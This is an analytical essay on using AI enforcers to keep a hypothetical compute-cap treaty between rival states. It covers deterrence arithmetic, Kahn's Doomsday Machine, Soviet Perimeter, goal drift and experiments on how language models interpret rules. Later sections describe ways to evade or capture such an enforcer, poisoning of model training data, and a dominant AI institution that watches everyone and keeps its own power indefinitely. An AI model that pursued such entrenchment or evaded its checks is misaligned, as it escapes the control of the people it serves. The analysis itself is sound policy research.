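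False alarms are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. If A has a chance *f* of suffering the penalty even when it complies, a breach raises that chance by only *p* − *f*. With *p* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.1, a breach adds 75 to A's expected loss, so A is again better off cheating.

The inequality treats a 60 per cent chance of losing 150 the same as a 6 per cent chance of losing 1,500. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the research organisation RAND, suspected that governments don't. In a passage collected in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), he suggested that a small, certain punishment may work better on criminals, but a small risk of utter destruction may work better on nations. Forethought's figures give the same result if states are averse to risk. An equal share is 5,000 units and the whole is 10,000. If A's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what it holds, a chance of about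 7.5 per cent of ending up with a single unit is enough to deter it from trying to take everything. If A values every unit equally, the chance must be about 50 per cent. But an enforcer with a deposit and a power switch can't reduce a great power to a single unit.

### How a fixed penalty loses its effect

Suppose the enforcer starts with three times A's military force and never adds to it, while A's force grows by 20 per cent a year. A catches up after *t* years, where

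1.2^*t* = 3, so *t* = ln 3 / ln 1.2 ≈ 6.0

If the enforcer had started with six times A's force, A would have needed 9.8 years. Each doubling of the initial lead therefore adds the same amount of time, less than four years. If rapid progress in AI let A double its force every year, a threefold lead would last about 19 months.

A deposit loses its effect in the same way. Even if A has a 90 per cent chance of losing its deposit of 150, a gain that starts at 80 and grows by 20 per cent a year exceeds the expected loss of 135 in under three years.

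A will also learn how to avoid the penalty. Kahn observed that someone evading an arms agreement knows everything the enforcer knew at signing, benefits from later research, and has the lifetime of the agreement to develop countermeasures. He was writing about inspection, but the same applies to a weapon or a circuit breaker whose design A approved years ago.

The states could let the enforcer grow too. Leskelä expects that even an arbitrator that only judges honesty would have to keep growing along with the agents it judges, using resources it collects from them. If the enforcer started three times as strong as A, and its force grew by 10 per cent a year while A's grew by 20, A would catch up in 12 to 13 years. But A is one of the contributors, and it can stop contributing once it is strong enough to consider breaking the agreement. An enforcer that held overwhelming power and expanded it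 without help would not depend on A's contributions, but agreeing to build one would be a very different decision for two rivals.

The states could also keep themselves vulnerable. Forethought gives the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear weapons so that each side stayed exposed to the other's. A and B could similarly promise not to protect their data centres against the enforcer, or each could keep a way of disabling the other's AI. This would stop A from reducing *L* by building a shield. It would do less to counter a rise in *G*, and Forethought concedes that the technologies a state needs to break away could be fairly easy to build up in secret.

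### Force, supplies, deposits and self-damage

An armed enforcer needs weapons, fuel, spare parts, bases and a way to reach its target. A can protect itself by burying or dispersing the enforcer's targets, or by attacking first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* summarises the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's argument that a country must base deterrence on the forces it would have left after an attack, rather than on all the forces it has. If the enforcer has three times A's force but A can destroy four-fifths of it by surprise, the enforcer is left with 60 per cent of A's force.

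Cutting off supplies is less violent, but it works only if A needs the thing and can't store it, make it or buy it elsewhere. The enforcer in the compute-cap agreement can cut A's grid power by opening a circuit breaker. But A could install gas turbines at its data centre and store enough fuel for the 60 days it needs to train a decisive model. An embargo on new chips would take longer to have an effect, because A's existing chips would keep running for years. Suppliers also lose money during a cut-off, so they have a reason to end it early.

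Forethought suggests a broader dependence, in which the two powers merge functions that each now performs separately, as the members of the European Union did with trade policy and, for many, currency. Leaving would then harm the power that left, even if nobody ordered a penalty. A could avoid this by rebuilding its own version of whatever it shares before it leaves.

The advantage of a deposit is that A hands over the penalty in advance, while it still wants the agreement. The enforcer doesn't have to overpower A, because the custodian only has to keep the deposit. The custodian must be beyond A's reach, and the deposit must be worth something without A's cooperation. Gold held in a neutral country would meet both conditions, but A's own government bonds would fail the second, since A could refuse to repay them.

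The main problem is that the deposit may be too small to deter cheating. Discussing deals between private parties, Forethought points out that escrow, in which a third party holds what the parties have staked, can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. This matters even more for states. In Forethought's example, each power starts with only 10 units. Even if A deposited everything it owned and was certain to lose it for cheating, it would give up only 10 units for a chance to gain 5,000. A could add to the deposit as it grew richer, but it would do so only while it still wanted the agreement. It could also pledge part of its future income, but Forethought doubts that private arbitrators could collect it without the coercive power of courts, so B would again have to rely on force.

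Deposits work better when the gain from a breach is limited. If A would gain 2 by running 110 units for a month, a deposit of 150 is more than enough.

The penalty could also come from one of Forethought's self-binding systems, which damage their own builder if it cheats. Under the compute-cap agreement, A could fit every data centre with a device that would destroy the chips there on the enforcer's order. Unlike a fixed deposit, this penalty would grow with every data centre A built. But B would need to know that each device was armed and connected, and that A had no data centres without one. A's engineers could disconnect the devices just before a breach. Anyone who could forge the enforcer's order, including B, could wreck A's computing industry.

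Officials may also refuse to install such a device. In *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine excerpt from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn remarks that policy-makers find a device aimed at their own population repugnant and would rather be killed by the other side. They might more readily accept one that destroyed only chips.

### Kahn's criteria and the Soviet Perimeter system

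The means to punish are not enough if nobody will use them. Kahn thought that a president who had calmed down after a nuclear attack would realise that nothing could undo the damage and that revenge might make little sense. An attacker who expects this has less to fear. Automatic retaliation removes the doubt about whether the president would strike back, which is much of the appeal of an AI enforcer.

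Kahn explored the idea with an imaginary Doomsday Machine. For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would bury a device that could destroy all human life and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Another version resembles an AI enforcer with an absurdly large penalty. Its computer would be well informed about world affairs and would punish any breach of a published criminal code for the Soviet Union. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine with their own code. Paragraph one of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine, a problem that a jointly built enforcer avoids.

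Kahn did not want anyone to build a Doomsday Machine. According to Wohlstetter's compendium, Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The Doomsday Machine was frightening and inexorable enough to maximise the chance that deterrence would work, but Kahn rejected it as "not sufficiently controllable". If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. Schelling made a similar case in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), calling for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

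A deterrent is frightening if *L* in the inequality is large, and inexorable if *p* is high. It is persuasive if the other side knows this. The remaining three criteria affect whether a government will build the deterrent, maintain it and leave it switched on. A fixed rule in verified software can make the decision to punish inexorable, but most of the criteria depend on other things.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, is the closest real example. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed a test on 13 November 1984 from interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The general staff, the top military command, sent a radio station a message containing part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles. In a war, this message would have allowed the station to act alone. If its sensors then detected nuclear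 explosions and a loss of contact with the general staff, it would have sent a launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles away, which would have flown over the missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting the order to fire. In the test, one such rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

The rule is short, but carrying it out required antennas, codes, command rockets, a small crew and missiles that could survive an attack. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers to survive, though it thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, was more pessimistic about the present system. Warrior Maven's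 *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes him as saying that Perimeter still functions but that "we will have little left" by the time it operates.

The former officials disagree about whether the system was ever fully automatic. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains interviews with several of them. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a working system that would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button. He added that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, but that the chief of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews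 with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that another general also said the Soviets had halted work on automatic triggers as too dangerous and unreliable, but that several interviewees said the trigger was deployed for use in crises.

Podvig's account is probably the best guide, because it draws on Soviet documents as well as memories. These documents show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but it lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. Blair thought the crew would only carry out mechanical procedures, but Podvig concludes that someone would still have had to assess the situation, though how much freedom the crew had is unknown.

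In both accounts, the leaders had to enable the system first. According to Podvig, Soviet forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership issued a preliminary command. If the leaders had never issued it, the retaliation rule would have had no effect, even if no one had altered it.

The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet commission overseeing military industry, wrote that even during an attack, a launch order could be issued only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), which published his notes, concludes that a false alarm from the early-warning system would not have been enough to start a war. RAND nevertheless treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main routes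 to an inadvertent nuclear war.

Perimeter did worst on persuasiveness. Soviet leaders did not adopt a proposal to tell the Americans whenever the automatic mode was on, though doing so might have discouraged a strike on the leadership. American intelligence tracked both missiles in the 1984 test but saw nothing remarkable in them. When Blair described the system nine years later, The Independent reported that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but not impossible. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

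A secret system could still reassure Soviet leaders that they didn't have to launch in haste, even if it did little to deter Americans. The compute-cap agreement would be a better deterrent, because A would know the enforcer's rule and could check the program. A would also need to believe that the enforcer could impose the penalty. The enforcer could cut power to one of A's sites for an hour each year, with observers from both states, to show that the breaker works. A drill with the deposit would be less convincing, because a bank that moves A's money when everyone knows it will be returned might not move it when the penalty is real.

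### Capturing the enforcer's means

A larger penalty also makes the enforcer more worth capturing, which is an old objection to a world police force. An army that could make A lose 150 could probably do the same to B, so whoever controlled it could dictate terms to both.

Forethought replies that jointly designed AI systems could have tamper-proof motivations. That would be a real advantage over a human army, whose officers A might win over.

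But A may not need to win over the AI if it can seize the AI's weapons. Suppose the enforcer commands armed drones, and some are in a depot in A. A's troops storm the depot and replace the enforcer's computers in the drones with their own. The enforcer's program is still running elsewhere with the right hash, and it would still try to punish A, but it now has fewer drones to do so and A has more.

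An AI system with an army can defend its depots as long as the army is clearly stronger than A's and can't be disabled from within. This defense is less reliable if A's contractors maintain the drones, or if A's factories supply parts in which engineers could hide a way to switch the drones off.

RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* suggested fitting dispersed nuclear weapons with locks that only coded combinations from responsible commanders would release. Such locks can help because a captor needs the codes as well as the weapons, but the protection depends on who holds the codes. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American and Russian militaries had custody of all the codes they needed to launch an attack, although people widely believed they needed essential codes from their presidents. An enforcer could likewise formally have sole authority over its weapons while a maintenance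 unit had everything needed to fire them.

The enforcer could also destroy its weapons rather than let A capture them. Korobushin told Hines that Soviet forces kept mines and other devices for blowing up their own missile silos if an enemy was about to overrun them. Destroying the enforcer's drones would keep A from using them against B, but it would also leave the enforcer with no means of punishing A, which might be all that A wanted.

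Smaller penalties are less tempting to capture. If A captures its own deposit, it only recovers what it paid in, and the power switch at A's data centre gives it no hold over B. But smaller penalties are also the least able to outweigh the gain from a permanent lead. Forethought is fairly unsure whether such a high-stakes deal is possible, though more hopeful than not, and notes that the states could combine several mechanisms. A and B might use deposits for minor breaches, power cuts for larger ones, and force only for an attempt to take everything.

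The parties could also spread the enforcer's force out. Suppose the enforcer has ten equal depots in ten countries and needs the drones from six to defeat A. To be safe, A would have to capture or disable five depots, which it could hardly do unnoticed. But if A's force grows by 20 per cent a year and the depots stay as they are, after three years the enforcer would need the drones from more than ten depots, and A could break the agreement without capturing any.

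## Fixed rules in a changed world

An enforcer that nobody can deceive, switch off or overpower may still enforce something the parties no longer want. Condition 6 is that its rule still means what the parties intended. A and B write the rule at signing, with that year's chips and AI systems in mind, and an unmodified enforcer keeps applying the same words for as long as it runs.

### Wording and purpose

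In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, which someone has to decide. Lon Fuller replied the same year that a rule's purpose matters even in the core. If veterans want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the truck is certainly a vehicle, but the people who made the rule probably weren't trying to keep it out.

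The cases a rule's wording covers can differ from the cases its makers wanted it to cover. The park ban covers too much if it keeps out an ambulance, and too little if it lets in a low-flying delivery drone. In the compute-cap agreement, the wording is "no more than 100 units" and the purpose is to stop either state from racing ahead. The two match fairly well at signing because the states chose the number to serve that purpose.

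Friedrich Waismann's *Verifiability* (1945) explains why a rule's words may not always fit the world. A word that seems precise today can become uncertain when something unexpected turns up, such as a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Waismann called this "open texture". He argued that more careful drafting can cure vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can list in advance everything that might turn up.

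Writing the rule as a program doesn't avoid the problem. A language model would still have to decide what goes into the total, and the parties may not notice the choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), which uses the case of an ambulance in the park, warns that a model's answer can look like a statement of fact while leaving out the competing interpretations that the dispute is about.

### Missing benchmarks and new machines

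To apply the cap, the enforcer needs a definition of a unit. Suppose an annex defines a unit as a certain score on a speed test for chips, and an industry body publishes every chip's score. The enforcer adds up the scores of all the chips A is running. Four kinds of change can disrupt this method. In the simplest, something the rule refers to disappears.

This happened to contracts tied to LIBOR, an average of the interest rates at which large banks in London estimated they could borrow from one another. Loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars used it to set payments. Regulators wound it down after a scandal over rigged estimates, when few real loans were left to base the estimates on. Most versions ended in December 2021 and the main dollar versions in June 2023. Many older contracts provided for a missing rate, but their drafters had expected it to be missing for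 only a day or two. Some said to use the last published figure, which would have turned a floating rate into a fixed one. A borrower whose loan kept the final three-month dollar rate would have paid about 5.5 per cent plus the lender's margin for the rest of the loan. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law that put a different rate into contracts with no workable fallback.

The industry body might likewise stop publishing its speed test. If the annex requires the enforcer to use the last published scores, chips designed afterwards have no score and add nothing to the total, so A can run as many of them as it likes. If the annex treats an unscored chip as a breach, A loses its deposit the first time it replaces old equipment.

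Developments that the drafters did not foresee can also make the terms unclear. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile as, roughly, an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. When the United States began flying armed drones years later, Russia argued that they fitted this definition. The United States answered that a drone takes off and returns to land, so it is an aircraft that carries weapons, not a missile. Russia's reading fitted the literal wording better, but the American reading was probably closer to what the negotiators intended. Neither side persuaded the other, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 over a separate dispute about a Russian missile.

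An enforcer could face the same question about the compute cap if the annex referred to "semiconductor chips" and A installed processors that compute with light. The enforcer would have to answer, and whichever state lost could say, with some justification, that it had never agreed to that interpretation.

### A measure that stops measuring

Rules often limit something easy to measure as a proxy for something that is hard to measure, and the proxy can later become inaccurate. In November 2025 the cryptocurrency firm Stream Finance disclosed that an outside manager had lost about $93 million of its funds. Its token xUSD, which was supposed to hold its value against the dollar, lost most of that value within days. Some lending programs valued xUSD collateral at a price fixed in their settings, so they still counted the loans as well secured.

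The people who fixed the price did so to stop anyone from pushing it up for an hour, as Eisenberg did with the token at Mango Markets. But a fixed price also doesn't fall when the token's market price collapses. If a program lends 80 cents against every token it values at a dollar, and the market price is 25 cents, anyone can buy tokens, borrow against them and default, making 55 cents on each.

The compute cap uses a speed test as its stand-in. Suppose the test measures one kind of arithmetic, and engineers find a way to train AI systems with a lower-precision kind. New chips get the same score as the old ones but do ten times as much useful work per unit. A runs 90 units and can now do what would have taken 900 at signing. The enforcer reads true reports, adds them up correctly and finds no breach. If B has the same chips, the two states are still equal, but each now has enough computing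 power to try to take the lead quickly. If only A has them, the cap holds B back while A gets further ahead.

This kind of change can be deliberate. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing and exchanging data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia offered the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The A800 fell outside the rule but was nearly as useful for many purposes. The United States rewrote the thresholds a year later.

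Nvidia only wanted to keep its customers, whereas A might gain a permanent lead. The cap fixes the number of units, so A has a strong incentive to get more work from each one. If ordinary progress raises the work per unit by 20 per cent a year, a tenfold increase takes nearly 13 years. If A's best engineers exploit what the speed test leaves out and achieve 60 per cent a year, it takes about five. Better chips have plenty of legitimate uses, so B would struggle to show that A was acting in bad faith. An unmodified enforcer also makes the investment safer for A, because A can be confident that the definition will be the same when the chips are ready.

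### When the concepts change

The most thorough kind of change replaces the concepts people used to write the rule. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) examined what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its ontology, its model of what exists, with a better one. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model and may not appear there at all. The agent can't pursue its goal until it has translated the goal into the new ontology.

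De Blanc proposed a way to translate a goal from an agent's old model to its new one. Let *U* be the goal, which assigns a value to each state of the old model. The agent looks for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, and values a new state *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)). De Blanc's program chose φ and a second map in the other direction so that each model could replace the other with as little loss as possible when predicting what the agent would see and what its actions would do.

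He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and matched the new middle square to each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about a half. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

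The same map is less exact for a goal in the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted the third of the four squares, the map would give the fourth of the five squares a value of 1 and the third a value of about 0.5. That ambiguity might be tolerable for a goal, but an enforcer has to decide whether to take a deposit.

The compute cap assumes that every computer belongs to one state or the other. Suppose that after 30 years much of the world's AI runs on shared machines in both territories, operated by companies that belong to neither state. A runs 60 units on its own machines, and the shared machines run 90. Counting half of the shared computing as A's brings its total to 105, which breaches the cap, while counting a third brings it to 90, which does not. The original rule gives no basis for choosing between these shares.

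De Blanc called his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also considered defining the goal by the agent's inputs, whose form doesn't change as the agent learns. He found this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world, and the inputs are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. In the compute-cap agreement, this would mean defining a breach by the meter reading. That definition would survive any change of concepts, but bypassing the meter would again be a loophole.

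### What the drafters can't foresee

A and B could try to deal with all this in the text of their agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that AI agents can search very long documents quickly, so states could write far more detailed treaties, including rules that take effect only if a particular technology appears. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe separates three problems for agreements made before advanced AI that people want to keep afterwards. This kind of drafting solves only the first.

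O'Keefe calls the first problem uncertainty. The parties know the possible outcomes but not which one will occur. They can write a rule for each if there aren't too many. Even ten yes-or-no questions about the future give 1,024 combinations, though many could share a rule.

Indeterminacy is worse, because the parties don't know what the possibilities are. Waismann's metal and the chips with coarser arithmetic are examples if nobody has thought of them. Unfamiliarity means that the later world may be very strange to the people drafting the agreement. They might list "most AI runs on shared machines" as a possibility and still not know what rule they would want if it happened.

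Ordinary contracts run into milder versions of these problems. O'Keefe gives the example of a business that takes a long lease on a neon sign before a war brings restrictions on lighting at night. The sign still works and the rent is still due, but the sign is useless to the business, which would have signed a different contract if it had foreseen the restrictions. Because advanced AI could quickly bring much larger changes, O'Keefe concludes that parties may have to postpone some binding decisions.

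### How treaty law handles change

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 already gives states rules for reading old treaties in new conditions. Article 31 requires an interpreter to give words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take into account the parties' later agreements about what the treaty means, how they have applied it, and other relevant international law. If the result is still ambiguous, or is plainly absurd, Article 32 allows the interpreter to look at the negotiating records and the circumstances in which the states signed.

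*Treaty-Following AI* argues that AI agents could follow this procedure to work out what a treaty allows them to do. An agent would learn the treaty's purpose from its text, so the states should state that purpose clearly. If the text only listed limits, agents could find loopholes. When only one of two possible readings gives the treaty its proper effect, the agent should choose that reading. It would search databases for later agreements and practice, and check the negotiating records if the meaning was still unclear. States could also write special definitions for terms that have no settled legal meaning, such as "self-replication".

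Knowing the purpose of the cap would help an enforcer most with new inventions. It could reasonably decide, for example, that a processor using light counts as a chip. It would help much less when the quantity being capped no longer tracks what the cap was meant to limit, because an enforcer interpreting a rule can only choose among meanings that the words can bear, and it can't read "100" as "10".

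Later practice is also a weak point, because the evidence for it lies outside the enforcer's program. The article describes a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day in 2025, probably to influence what language models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. A could similarly fill public archives with claims that everyone has always counted units the way A prefers. The article suggests letting agents rely only on authenticated records, which would stop most of this. An agent may also favour the state that deploys it. The article distinguishes the best reading of a treaty from readings that are merely defensible, and suggests that states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests when choosing among defensible readings. A jointly built enforcer should have less of this bias, since neither state would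 approve a program that favoured the other.

When interpretation fails, Article 62 sometimes lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. States can invoke the article only in exceptional circumstances, as Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* notes. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use it to leave a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube, although communism had since fallen and the project's economic prospects had worsened.

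B would probably fail too. It could show that the meaning of 100 units was essential to its consent. But everyone expected chips to improve in some way, and B's own obligation has not changed. It must still stay under 100 units, and losing the benefit of the deal does not make that burden heavier. Even if B succeeded, it would only win the right to leave or suspend the treaty. That would also free A from the cap, and A would still have better chips.

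### Whether language models agree about rules

An enforcer that interprets its rule is useful to A and B only if they can predict its interpretation. Several experiments have tested whether language models reach the same verdict from the same text.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models to judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules, adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of them. Such disagreement can be common even when models mostly agree. If each model independently departed from a shared view in 15 per cent of cases, at least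 one would dissent more than half the time. The rules were also much vaguer than a limit of 100 units, though no vaguer than the purpose of such a limit.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found moderate agreement among three leading models of the time when they judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Each pair agreed on between 67.5 and 76.8 per cent of the responses. The three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

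Clearer wording helps. He and colleagues had a model read five of the most disputed rules in 12 different ways borrowed from legal practice, and used another model to reword the rules until the readings converged. Small edits removed most of the disagreement. But one of the original rules required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new version only forbade them to promote or condone it. A response that never mentions torture satisfies the new version but arguably not the original. Most people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, but A's and B's lawyers would probably have disputed this one.

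Making a set of rules more detailed can make AI models apply it less consistently. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether conversations broke any of a set of rules, then asked about each rule separately. The answers conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of cases with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with 57. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. A model flagged this as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but reported no violation when given the whole set.

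Part of the increase is arithmetic, because a longer list gives more chances for a stray verdict. If each separate check wrongly found a violation 1 per cent of the time, 57 checks would produce at least one false finding in 44 per cent of cases. But between 65 and 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, got significantly different verdicts inside the full set, and nearly all of those verdicts were more lenient, which the arithmetic doesn't explain. This is a problem for the very detailed treaties that *Treaty-Following AI* recommends, because every clause A and B add to cover a future technology might make the enforcer slightly more lenient about the cap itself. Liao and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by training a model to be more consistent and by restructuring the rules. Telling models to go through the rules one by one helped some and made others worse.

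A treaty between rivals would probably also be written in two languages and contain many exceptions. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested the effects of both using 12 rules for counselling conversations, in English and Korean. Agreement between models from different companies was 0.745 with the English rules and 0.687 with the Korean ones, on a scale like the one above. The odds of disagreement were 5.6 times as high for rules with a negation, condition or exception as for plain positive ones. A single model gave contradictory verdicts on 11 to 15 per cent of pairs of rules that meant the same thing. When a client only hinted that an exception applied, 43 to 92 per cent of verdicts followed the literal wording, depending on the model and the language.

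Han and Kim used mostly cheap models, and a stronger one they ran for comparison contradicted itself much less often. Better models will presumably make fewer such errors, but some disagreements are not errors. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), eight models translated a legal clause on biometric data into formal logic. Four read it as exempting any use by law enforcement, while the other four also required that the data had been lawfully acquired. Engineers could prove that a program follows either version.

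A and B would run one approved model, so they wouldn't face these disagreements every day. But the experiments show how much a verdict can depend on the choice of model rather than the text. When the states approve a model, they also approve its habits of interpretation, including those that appear only in situations neither state has tested.

### Drift or a proper response

An enforcer may change its verdicts because of what it learns about the new world. Finnveden and colleagues ask which changes count as drift and which as appropriate reactions to new information. They say the answer depends on the goal.

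Suppose the enforcer reads ten years of research on the new chips, concludes that 90 of today's units do the work of 900 old ones, and orders A to pay. A fresh copy of the approved program, given only the speed-test scores, would find A 10 units under the cap. A says the enforcer has abandoned the rule it was built to apply, while B says it has finally understood the facts. A is right about the agreement's wording, and B is right about its purpose.

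The hash can't settle the argument, because it matches for both copies. It would match even if B had bribed someone to feed the enforcer false research that exaggerated what A's chips can do.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of drift. The enforcer's new aims may contradict its original ones under any sensible reading. A less informed copy, given a short and accurate summary of what the enforcer now wants, may be confident that the enforcer has broken a rule it was never supposed to break. Or the enforcer's verdict may depend on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

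The test by summary can go either way in this case, depending on which of two accurate summaries the original copy is given. It would surely object to "The enforcer now punishes a state for running 90 units", but would probably approve of "The enforcer now punishes a state that has enough computing to race ahead". Finnveden and colleagues recognise that different summaries can lead to different judgements, and propose giving different summaries to several fresh copies and letting them confer. That may make the result much less arbitrary, but if A and B never decided whether they cared more about the number or the reason for it, the copies can't find out by conferring.

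They also mention a drastic alternative in which an institution with enough power, and enough fear of drift, halts technological progress so that no unfamiliar case ever arises. The enforcer in the compute-cap agreement lacks that power, because neither its deposit nor its power switch would stop A's engineers from designing a better chip.

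## Enforcers that use judgement or can be amended

The enforcer in the compute-cap agreement applies a rule to whatever reports it receives. A more capable one could instead have a goal, such as preventing either state from ever taking everything. If A used a cable to bypass a power meter, the rule-following enforcer would read 100 and do nothing. An enforcer with a goal might notice that A's cooling equipment was working too hard for 100 units and send inspectors. It might also store fuel in case A cut its power, order spare chips years early, and demand a larger deposit as A's possible gain grew. It would recognise when better chips had made the old limit useless.

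This is the best reply to the objections so far. If the program that B verified looks after its own sensors, hosts and means of punishment, proving that it is unmodified supports much more than the first of the six conditions.

### An enforcer that protects itself

Finnveden and colleagues set out the fullest version of this idea. They argue that nobody on Earth could overthrow an institution that had uncontested military and economic dominance, could produce any number of AI agents that reliably shared its goals, and tried to keep its power for as long as possible.

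Dominance means that, at the start, nobody can defeat or outproduce the institution. Its supply of loyal agents makes it independent of human cooperation. A human government needs soldiers, engineers and bankers, who can refuse to cooperate, but this institution's own agents would generate its electricity, build its chips and collect its penalties. People could no longer harm it by withholding their help and would have to attack it, which it could watch for. The drive to keep control matters because, without it, a dominant institution might let a rival catch up.

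Watching everyone would be expensive at first. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight AI chips that together matched or exceeded a common estimate of the human brain's computing speed. At that price, one such system for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But Finnveden and colleagues note that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. The yearly cost would fall to about $19 trillion after two decades at the slowest rate, or to about $2 trillion after one decade at the fastest.

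The institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone. It might be enough to stop others from acquiring weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, building a rival of similar strength, or escaping into space. But an AI system may not understand what a much more capable one is doing, so the institution would have to keep up with the best AI or ban anything better than its own.

If all three premises hold, the argument that unmodified software will keep its commitments mostly works. A can't hide a data centre if the enforcer's agents make all the chips, and it can't win over the bank if those agents hold the deposit. B still has to know that the approved program is running and that its goal is right. The goal matters far more than before, because the enforcer would defend a mistaken goal as effectively as a good one. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out every source of drift in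 those goals. They are most confident about an institution lasting millions of years on Earth, because it could accept complete stagnation, which A and B probably wouldn't accept.

### Why rivals might refuse

A and B each fear that the other will gain a decisive lead. A dominant enforcer would have such a lead over both from the day it was finished.

B's earlier threshold of 54 per cent for signing is based on a worst outcome in which B is left with a single unit, worth 0. Permanent rule by a machine with the wrong goals could be much worse. Suppose B values that at −10, compared with 2 for having no deal and 3.7 for a deal that holds. To sign, B then needs to be about 88 per cent sure that the enforcer's goals are right.

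Building the enforcer also recreates the commitment problem it is supposed to solve. The enforcer becomes dominant only once A and B have handed over enough of their forces, and until then either can stop disarming. If A disarms first, B can attack. They could disarm in small, equal steps, but at some point each state would have its last chance to win by force, which is when Fearon's model predicts conflict.

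Finnveden and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. They argue that such an institution is feasible if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up, and they think getting that agreement is a much larger obstacle than cost. Forethought adds that decision-makers might find the most promising AI enforcement mechanisms too strange or untested, even if they would work.

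The states could start with a shorter commitment. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might first invest in only a few decades of stability and extend this later. A shorter commitment is easier to sign, but the enforcer still depends on its hosts and suppliers until it is dominant. It can ask for an inspection when the meters look wrong, but A can refuse.

### Fresh copies as judges

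An enforcer with a goal has to keep learning so it can apply that goal to situations nobody foresaw, which brings back the risk that learning changes the goal.

Finnveden and colleagues would therefore give difficult or important cases to the fresh, differently briefed copies that they also suggest using to test for drift. These copies would have no history that could have corrupted them, and would learn only what they need for the case. Some would advise on how to brief the others. The institution would often reset agents that do routine work. If a job requires long experience, less experienced copies would supervise the agent and could block anything catastrophic.

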